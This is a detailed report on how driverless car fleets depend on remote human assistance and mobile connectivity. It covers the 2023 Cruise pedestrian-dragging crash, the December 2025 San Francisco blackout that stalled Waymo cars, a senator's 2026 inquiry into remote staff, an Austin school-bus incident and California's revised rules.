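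The Cruise car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop, nearly nine seconds after it first hit her.

Exponent found that the main cause was the software's mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, so the software recorded a collision at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the software tried to move the car to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in that lane, but its stored map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software searched for another place to stop.

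The software never recognised that the car was dragging a person, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because the software detected a fault when the left rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. Cruise ranked faults on five levels. At the second, a car could finish its trip; at the third, it pulled over; at the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections; and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. The wheel fault triggered the fourth level. Without it, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have driven up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

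All the links were working. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline, which shows that remote staff had live video and sound within five seconds of the impact. One worker later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". It had started to move about two seconds after the impact, without requesting human input. Eight minutes after the crash, rescuers used its connection to ask the staff to keep the car where it was.

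Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. Exponent's findings support him. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman also suggests that public criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. This guess is plausible, but neither report establishes it.

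His advice concerns collisions, and it would work even without a connection, because the car would stay still by default. When a car has only lost its signal and hasn't hit anything, there is little reason to suspect that someone is underneath it, and moving to the kerb is usually safer than blocking a lane. But the car still has to find a suitable space and check that its path is clear, using the same sensors and map that failed here.

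The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video but that poor internet connections had interrupted it, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. The firm found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. In early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

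### How often the cars needed help

After the fleet came off the road, a dispute began over how much the cars had relied on human help. In November 2023, The New York Times reported in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Citing two people familiar with the operation, it also reported that workers intervened to assist a car every 2.5 to 5 miles.

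Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the technology forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time on average. He did not dispute the mileage figure but said it counted how often a car opened a session with remote staff. By his account, cars often opened a session before it was clear they needed help, and many solved the problem before a person had looked. Many other sessions were requests for confirmation that took seconds. Some took longer and involved guiding the car through a difficult scene.

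The staffing ratio covers more than remote help, because a robotaxi company also needs people to retrieve, clean, charge and repair its cars. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars on the road. Even that ratio depends on how quickly a company wants to respond at busy times, as well as on how much help the cars need.

The other two figures can describe the same fleet. The Times's figure makes the help sound much more frequent than Vogt's does because it counts sessions rather than minutes. Suppose a car averages 10 mph in city traffic, including stops, and so covers 2.5 to 5 miles in 15 to 30 minutes. If it spends 2 to 4 per cent of that time in one session, the session lasts between 18 and 72 seconds.

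Neither figure measures how often the cars could not proceed without help. The mileage figure overstates this by including sessions that the car could have done without. The time figure depends heavily on how fast the staff work. If they had finished each session in half the time, the percentage would have halved, but the cars would have been stuck just as often. A car that needs one five-second answer to leave an intersection spends almost no time in assistance, but it would block the intersection without that answer.

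Both figures also leave out cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't. The car in the October crash started pulling over before a worker could advise it, and a count of requests would not show that it needed a person's judgement.

To measure how often its cars needed remote help to continue, Cruise would have had to withhold that help, on a closed course or in simulation, and count how many cars found a safe way forward alone. It would also have had to set a time limit, since a car that frees itself after ten minutes has already caused a traffic jam. The resulting rate would allow an estimate of how far a car could travel without a network connection. Vogt's reply did not include such a rate, and US operators have not published current intervention rates that could be used instead.

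### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

At the end of 2022, Vogt announced "the golden years of AV expansion" (Michigan Public, 2023). He resigned in November 2023. Cruise also dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reported that Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024 because they braked unexpectedly, a problem it had already fixed with a software update. NHTSA then closed the investigation it had opened in December 2022 into braking and immobile cars. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work and moved the technology into driver assistance for private cars.

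## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. The outage knocked out traffic lights across whole districts and stopped many of Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo had designed the cars to cross intersections with failed lights by themselves, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to remote staff first. That evening they sent more requests than the staff could answer. Nothing in the later filings points to a failed fleet server, the fault at issue in Wuhan three months later.

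### From the first dark signals to the restart

The power cut began shortly after 1 p.m. and then spread, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The utility, PG&E (2026), traced it to a fire at its Mission Substation. City officials urged residents to avoid unnecessary travel and asked drivers to treat dark signals (traffic lights without power) as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then go in order of arrival.

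Early in the blackout, firefighters who set out for the substation at 2.18 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get through. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, describes this in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it filed with the CPUC together with the city's emergency services. In its own CPUC filing, Waymo (2026) maintained that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours. It began calling some cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power, and it was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m.

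At about 5 p.m., remote staff were receiving far more requests than usual. Cars waiting at dark intersections made the congestion worse. An ambulance that set out at 5.14 p.m. encountered a stopped Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5.32 p.m., firefighters left for a fire in Chinatown. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5.43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

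By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car that was keeping a fire engine from reaching the same fire. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained their messages, and Mass Transit reprinted the newspaper's report as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Empty cars still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot, so the suspension did not clear the streets. Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back in waves. The city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m. At 8.24 p.m. Mawakana texted Lurie that all the locations he had listed were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back.

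At 5 a.m. on Sunday, more than 20,000 customers still had no electricity, according to AP's *Power restored to most in San Francisco after massive outage* (2025). Fortune reported that Waymo resumed service that afternoon, except in areas still without power.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

At a CPUC hearing on 9 January 2026, a judge asked how many Waymo vehicles had stopped. Waymo's lawyer replied that the number itself was a trade secret. According to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), he argued that anyone who compared the number with a map of the dark traffic signals could work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Waymo had already given preliminary figures to CPUC staff and the DMV in confidence. Three weeks after the hearing, it voluntarily published the count.

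Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the area without power at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The CPUC's definition covers stops in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Some later accounts confuse stops with cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though only 829 were in the area.

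The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the others, and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED there were 62 retrievals. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The count of 1,593 stops is a poor measure of how often cars failed to handle a dark traffic signal. It includes stops behind other stationary vehicles and in ordinary congestion. Waymo also argued that, without an expert review of each stop, it was impossible to be certain that the car had needed the help it received. But the count excludes stops shorter than two minutes, even though a car stopped at a busy intersection for 90 seconds also obstructs traffic.

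Waiting times would be more useful, but Waymo has not published them. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA. The city has figures for a few individual delays, such as 40 minutes for the ambulance and 41 minutes for a public transport vehicle. These don't show the average delay, since few people would report a car that moved off after two minutes.

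City staff identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car, and seven described Waymo cars blocking public transport. SFMTA believes many more incidents went unrecorded because staff had more urgent work. Emergency crews recorded moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of two.

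The telephone hotline also failed. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar failure occurred during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

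### Too few staff or a poor connection

Three days after the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a sudden increase in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had not caused this problem in smaller power cuts.

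According to the January filing, a car that has sent a confirmation request at a dark signal waits until a staff member deals with it. Waymo does not mention a time limit after which the car would decide for itself, such as the one Boss had in 2007. This cautious rule works well as long as replies arrive quickly.

Waymo's cars made 7,000 crossings at dark intersections, but the company has not said how many followed a reply from staff, so the figure does not show that the cars could cross without help. A car that waited ten minutes at an intersection for confirmation before crossing may count as a success.

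In an earlier statement, Waymo also blamed "local connectivity" for delays in confirming that cars could proceed, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Neither the blog post nor the January filing repeats this. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that outside experts had also suspected that the blackout disrupted mobile service and cut the cars off from the remote staff.

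A weak or congested mobile connection is a more plausible explanation than a complete loss of service. A complete loss can't be the main explanation, because enough requests reached the staff to create a backlog, and most of the stopped cars eventually moved on. A poor connection would have worsened the staff shortage, because people take longer to reply when the video is poor.

### What a power cut does to mobile service

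A mobile mast runs on mains electricity. When the power fails, it switches to batteries if it has them, and at some sites to a generator. Large masts tend to have more backup than small cells, the low-power units that carriers mount on lamp posts and buildings to add capacity in busy streets.

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 showed how such a failure unfolds. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, published an analysis of the Spanish networks by the testing company Ookla. Small cells and other sites with little or no battery power went offline within 30 minutes. After two hours, about 12 per cent of users on the worst-affected network had no service. The losses then slowed, probably because the larger sites still had battery power, but increased again through the afternoon and evening as those batteries ran down.

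The masts that still work have to carry more traffic, because phones near a failed mast connect to the next one and people whose home broadband has failed switch to mobile data. In an analysis quoted by BeBeez, Ookla judged that this extra load probably played a significant part in slowing the networks.

Carriers may also reduce capacity to make their batteries last. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* describes how Portuguese operators switched off 5G in stages, because its high-capacity radios use two to three times as much power as a basic 4G radio. They also gave priority to calls and text messages. These measures are sensible in an emergency, but they are bad for robotaxis, which have to send video and might struggle to do so even while phones nearby still work.

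San Francisco's mobile networks probably suffered less than Spain's, since most of the city kept its electricity and carriers could bring in generators from outside. Network outages may still have contributed to the surge in Waymo's requests for remote assistance, which came about four hours after the power failed, when masts' backup batteries built to last a few hours would have been running out. But 5 p.m. was also dusk on one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the intersections may have become harder for the cars to interpret. Data from the carriers' masts could help to separate these causes.

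Backup power at mobile masts varies by location and operator. According to a technical report hosted by DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, countries have reached no consensus on backup power. Norway requires at least two hours, while Australia has a voluntary scheme that provides 12 hours at a limited number of sites. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, found in *Resilience guidance and mobile RAN power back up* that UK operators differ in how many sites they equip and how long the batteries last.

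California requires 72 hours of backup power only in districts with a high risk of wildfire, so the rule is unlikely to cover most masts in the dense centre of San Francisco. Even inside those districts, about 28 per cent of wireless sites remain vulnerable to outages, according to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Update Communications Emergency Preparedness and Network Resiliency Program* (2025). Carriers can meet the requirement with mobile generators, but the CPUC warned that these might leave a gap at the start of a major outage. A robotaxi operator needs the network most in those first hours, before it has got its cars off the road.

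The CPUC has been considering since July 2025 whether to extend the rule to other areas. A consumer group and a trade union want it to cover earthquake zones. Their *Reply Comments of The Utility Reform Network and the Communications Workers* (2026) points out that CPUC staff inspected only 97 of 17,525 sites in 2023 and still found some with no backup. The carriers oppose new requirements, which they say would cost billions of dollars. Verizon added that the obstacles to installing backup power at small cells have hardly changed since the CPUC adopted the current rules.

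### How the queue of cars builds up

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests each car sent or how long staff took to answer them. The inputs to the following calculation are therefore invented, except for the number of staff, which matches the roughly 70 people Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet.

Suppose 1,000 cars are driving through a blackout. Each sends an average of five requests an hour while moving, and after each request it waits until one of 70 staff answers. If a request takes one minute to handle, the staff can answer 4,200 an hour. A thousand moving cars would send 5,000, so a queue forms.

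The queue levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. As more cars get stuck, fewer are left to reach another dark signal, until the moving cars send only as many requests as the staff can answer. With one-minute requests, this happens when 840 cars are moving, each sending five requests an hour, for a total of 4,200. Staff are helping another 70 cars, which leaves 90 in the queue. The staff finish 70 requests a minute, so a car that joins the queue waits about 1.3 minutes.

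Now suppose each request takes three minutes. The staff can then answer only 1,400 requests an hour, and 280 moving cars make enough requests to keep all the staff busy. While the staff help 70 cars, another 650 wait in the queue for about 28 minutes each.

| Time to handle one request | Cars moving | Cars getting an answer | Cars in the queue | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 960 | 40 | 0 | none |
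| 1 minute | 840 | 70 | 90 | 1.3 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 420 | 70 | 510 | 15 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 280 | 70 | 650 | 28 minutes |

Once all the staff are busy, every extra minute of handling time adds about 13 minutes to the wait. There are roughly 14 cars per staff member, so a car may have to wait behind 13 others, each taking an extra minute. When requests take less than about 54 seconds each, there is hardly any queue. A fleet can therefore run smoothly for months and then stall because each answer takes a minute or two longer than usual.

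In a blackout, remote workers are likely to take longer to answer a car's request, because pedestrians and drivers are improvising, police officers may be directing traffic by hand, and the worker has to look in several directions before confirming that the car can go. A poor mobile connection adds to the delay. The two causes that Waymo gave, too many requests and bad connectivity, would then have made each other worse.

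The queue also builds quickly. If each request took three minutes, the queue would reach half its final length in about eight minutes and nine-tenths in under half an hour. A manager who waited for complaints from the street would act too late. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests began to surge.

In this example, doubling Waymo's staff from 70 to 140 would shorten the queue, but 300 cars would still be waiting more than six minutes each for help with a three-minute request. Cutting requests from five per car per hour to one would eliminate the queue with the original 70 staff.

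Taking cars off the road early would also work. If each request takes three minutes, 70 people can serve 350 cars without a queue, and 280 of those cars are moving at any moment. With all 1,000 cars out, the number moving is still 280, so the extra 650 only take up space on the road.

The calculation uses averages, but real requests arrive in bursts, and staff also have to help cars in other cities. Waymo had at most 829 cars in the affected area, and not all of them at once, so the figure of 650 is not an estimate of what happened there. In the model, a car can drive off as soon as it gets its answer, but cars in San Francisco couldn't always do so.

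### What the critics wanted and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who had criticised Cruise's reliance on its network connection, saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. He told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having problems.

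The queue calculation supports him, since removing cars early removes little useful traffic once the staff are overloaded. It is harder to say when Waymo should have acted. Waymo said its cars were operating adequately until about 5 p.m., and a company that withdrew its fleet at every local power cut would leave many passengers without a ride. But by 3 p.m. Waymo knew that its own buildings had lost power, and the city was asking people to stay off the roads.

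Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, which could block streets and bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle one. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, called for regulation of remote operation. Both wanted to require additional permits for operators whose fleets pass a certain size, according to LexisNexis (2025).

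A threshold based on fleet size makes sense because the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the number of cars. Ten cars with one person to help them and 1,000 cars with 100 people have the same staffing ratio, but only the larger fleet can block streets across a city. SFMTA similarly asked the CPUC to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city.

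*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, set out several possible causes shortly after the blackout. If all wireless communication had failed, Smith wrote, the cars could not have received the help they seemed to need. He did not know whether Waymo had a backup such as a second mobile network or a satellite link. He also suggested that remote staff may have sent suggestions that the cars rejected. A deputy fire chief told the supervisors in March that remote staff sometimes can't get a stopped car to move, though nobody has shown that this was common during the blackout.

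Smith's other explanation is the order in which staff answer requests. He had noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. If car A is stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocks car B, a worker who answers B first can't get it moving, and the answer may be out of date by the time A has gone. A system that handles each car separately can therefore waste a lot of work. Smith suggested that staff may need to free certain cars first, which requires a view of the whole intersection. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

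Smith also thinks a car should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it waits for help by stopping in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver wouldn't stop. Many of Waymo's cars did this.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra human check.

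Waymo has moved in the direction Riggs suggested. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and send fewer confirmation requests. An internal alert also warns Waymo's managers when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and reported that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added. They also did not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software.

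The software update reduces the number of requests per car, which has the largest effect in the queue calculation. It removes a useful safety check if staff regularly caught the car's mistakes, such as misreading a cyclist or a police officer, but little is lost if they almost always confirmed what the car already intended to do. Waymo has not published the share of requests in which staff disagreed with the car.

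The update may also depend on the mobile network. Waymo says it marks the region and the cars then receive the information. A car that lost its connection before the message arrived might still request confirmation and wait for a reply it could not receive. Most cars seem to have stayed connected in December, so the blackout did not test this case.

### Tesla's cars had people at the wheel

While Waymo's cars were blocking intersections, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected. The Fox Business article *Elon Musk takes dig at Waymo after San Francisco blackout* reported the remark alongside his video of stationary Waymo cars. Smart Cities Dive noted that the Tesla vehicles had human drivers on board.

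Tesla's lawyer confirmed at the CPUC hearing in January that the company operated no autonomous vehicles in California and that its ride service there used Level 2 cars. At Level 2, software can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. In a later filing, Tesla (2026) wrote that these cars had completed all their rides on the day of the blackout without interruption.

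That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how Tesla's software performs, because Tesla's cars had drivers. A driver at a dark signal can look around, wave another car through and press the accelerator, as taxi drivers did all over the city. Tesla gave no figures for how often its drivers took over at dark signals, or for how the cars would have behaved if they hadn't, and both are needed to compare the two systems.

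The filing also presented Tesla's use of US-based remote staff as an advantage, partly because it improves network connectivity. Some of Waymo's staff work in the Philippines, which had also angered a San Francisco supervisor. But Waymo told the supervisors that the location of its staff had made no difference. Cars waited several minutes because too few staff were free to answer, and an extra 100 milliseconds of latency can't explain delays that long.

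Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, would have been a better comparison because the vehicles it was running in the city had no conventional driver's seat. When the judge asked in January whether the blackout had affected those vehicles, Zoox's lawyer replied that the company had not had enough time to prepare an answer.

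## What US companies disclosed about their remote staff in 2026

On 3 February 2026, six weeks after the San Francisco blackout, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about the remote staff who help driverless vehicles to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Markey, 2026). He asked what the staff may do, how often they help, where they work, how long messages take and what happens if the connection fails.

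At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its remote staff worked overseas. The companies replied by letter between 17 February and 26 March, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on 31 March. A senator's letter has no legal force, so the companies could choose what to disclose, and none of the seven said how often their remote staff help.

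### What the remote staff can do

Six of the seven companies say they limit their staff to remote assistance. When a May Mobility vehicle plans a move outside its pre-approved behaviour, it submits the plan to a person, who approves it or suggests another. Similarly, if a Motional car stops in a congested pick-up area, a worker may suggest two lane changes to get round the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

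Tesla also allows remote driving, as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The car's software first checks the quality of the connection and the state of the vehicle. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or the fire brigade. This would have been useful during the San Francisco blackout in December, when crews had to retrieve dozens of Waymo cars, although blackouts make it hard to get a connection good enough for remote driving.

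Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Even at that speed, a worker who decides when a car moves and at what angle is doing more than giving advice. The tool illustrates a point Markey made in February, that the line between operating a vehicle and giving it specific instructions can be hard to see in practice.

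| Company | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 (US staff), 250 (staff abroad), medians |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, or 500 at worst |
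| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, through outside contractors. They need a Philippine driving licence, good English and training in US road rules. A US-based team handles crashes, dealings with police and other complicated events. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

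### Latency and the wait for an answer

Markey's report describes the variation in latency figures as a safety problem, because each company seems to have set its own limit. It also notes that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer for overseas staff than for US staff. The figures are hard to compare, since some are medians or averages and others are worst cases. Motional's cars also had supervisors on board, so a slow reply mattered less.

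The extra 100 milliseconds of latency to the Philippines hardly matters when staff are advising a stationary car. Latency matters most for Tesla, because its staff may drive the cars remotely, but Tesla gave no latency figure.

Markey had asked how long it takes for a person to start dealing with a vehicle's request, and then how long the vehicle takes to carry out the person's instruction. Most of the companies answered a narrower question. The figures in the table cover only data transmission and leave out the wait for a free worker, which was the main problem in the blackout.

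Waymo came closest to answering Markey's question about response times, but it did not provide the worst case, which he had also requested. It wrote that the average time from request to reply, including the worker's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". This is reassuring about an ordinary day, but an average over millions of miles would barely change if several hundred cars waited many minutes on one Saturday evening.

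### How much the cars depend on help

The companies argue that remote staff only advise and that the vehicle makes the decisions. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicted with actual conditions or created a safety risk, even if a worker had based it on out-of-date images. Waymo considers the number of help requests irrelevant to how well its system drives, because its cars also send them as a precaution.

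Markey's office replies that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without knowing how often people help them. In his letter to NHTSA, which is more balanced than the report, Markey (2026) accepts that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

Waymo is right that raw counts would include requests the car didn't need to make, as Cruise's figures did. But Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would leave out those unnecessary requests. Waymo must have some data on this, since it told him that cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves, but it withheld the numbers as a trade secret.

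May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so their rates would not be comparable. A common definition would make them comparable. In an example of the confusion from Markey's February letter, a former Waymo remote worker reportedly said he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while the company reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. A disengagement normally means that the system stopped driving or a person took over, so remote staff could advise a car many times without any of it counting as a disengagement.

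Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. Its cars have presumably become better at driving around such obstacles. But Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

Waymo listed its ratio of staff to vehicles as a trade secret, but disclosed in the same letter that about 70 people were on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Not all the vehicles are on the road at once, but even if half were parked, there would be more than 20 per worker. One person can't drive or continuously watch that many, so the ratio supports Waymo's statement that its staff respond only to individual requests.

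The ratio also limits how much help the cars can receive. Waymo reported more than four million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles an hour. Seventy people working without a pause could give each mile between 10 and 11 seconds of attention. If an answer takes 30 seconds, they could give at most one every 2.8 miles.

If Waymo's 70 remote staff were busy all the time, they would give one answer about every 2.8 miles, which is similar to the rate of one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles that The New York Times reported for Cruise. If they were busy only a tenth of the time, they would give one every 28 miles. Both are possible, so we can't tell from the ratio of staff to cars how much Waymo's cars depend on remote help.

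A company can have more vehicles per remote worker if its cars need less help or if it lets them wait longer for it. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen and that it would adjust its staffing as they fell further. If it still had 70 people on duty for the 4,488 vehicles it had in November 2026, each person would cover about 64 vehicles. That would be enough on a normal day if the cars had improved enough, but it would leave fewer people per car in a blackout.

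Zoox said it guards against this by tracking how busy its remote staff are. It can activate more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available for rides. Reducing the number of robotaxis would help most in a blackout, provided that the company acts before a queue forms and the withdrawn cars can park without help.

### A wrong answer in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, tests the companies' main assurance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate companies, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

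Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which in Texas requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car set off. Nobody was hurt.

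The car could have rejected the answer but didn't, which exposes a weakness in the claim that the vehicle decides. A car may request help interpreting something because its software is uncertain, so it has less reason to override the reply than when its sensors detect an obstacle in a proposed path.

The case also complicates the claim that requests for help are just an extra precaution. The car had already correctly stopped, and the worker's answer made matters worse. It is unclear from the NTSB's account whether the car would have stayed stopped or passed anyway if nobody had answered.

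Poor video, a bad viewing angle or carelessness are more plausible explanations for the incident than the two possibilities Markey's report raises, that the worker had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered old pictures. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff was not to blame. The car was standing still in front of a bus whose signals were already on, so a picture from a fraction of a second earlier should have shown the same thing. Waymo measures its staff on both correctness and speed, and a worker in a hurry may look less carefully.

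One mistake doesn't show how often remote staff give wrong answers. Markey had asked for every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part, so Waymo could have provided some context. Motional answered that it had had no such crash or near-miss. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, five weeks after the Austin incident. The NTSB published its account two weeks later.

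Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before this, and remote staff were not always involved. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a software defect that could make a car stop for a bus and then drive on before the bus had switched off its signals. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles, and the Austin car passed the bus about a month after Waymo filed the recall. A software update can correct how a car interprets flashing lights, but it can't prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer unless it also changes when the car requests help and which answers it accepts.

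On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether Waymo's update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March. The NTSB has not determined the cause of the January incident. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

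### California's rules for links and remote staff

California's DMV first permitted driverless testing on 2 April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026). From the start, applicants needed a two-way communication link with their cars. In its letter to Markey, Zoox cited the DMV's training requirements for remote staff. Nuro wrote that the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits.

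California's DMV approved a major revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes the separate standards the new rules set for remote drivers and remote assistants. The DMV had originally proposed requiring permits for both groups, but the final version requires them only for remote drivers. Remote assistants must hold a valid driving licence.

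It makes sense to set stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants, because a remote driver can cause a crash directly. But a remote assistant made the Austin mistake. A licence requirement would not have prevented it, since Waymo already requires its staff to have one. Training and testing assistants on the questions they receive from cars would be more relevant.

The revised rules also let public officials send driverless vehicles an electronic instruction to leave an area, and companies must respond promptly. This addresses a gap exposed after the blackout, when Waymo would not commit to connecting San Francisco's "avoid the area" messages to its software. The instruction still has to reach the car through the company's server and a mobile network, so it won't help with a car that has lost its connection. The trade publication Trucking Dive reported that some of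 the new provisions took effect at once and others later.

A separate state law, in force since 1 July 2026, requires each driverless car to have a two-way voice device, in addition to the telephone hotline, so that emergency crews beside the car can speak to someone working remotely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) explains that this person must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These duties also depend on a working connection and an available staff member, especially if the car has no steering wheel.

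Companies that carry paying passengers must get DMV permits first and then permission from the CPUC. *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington, states that the DMV revision left the CPUC's requirements unchanged. In spring 2026, the CPUC was still working on new rules in the proceeding where it had questioned Waymo about the blackout.

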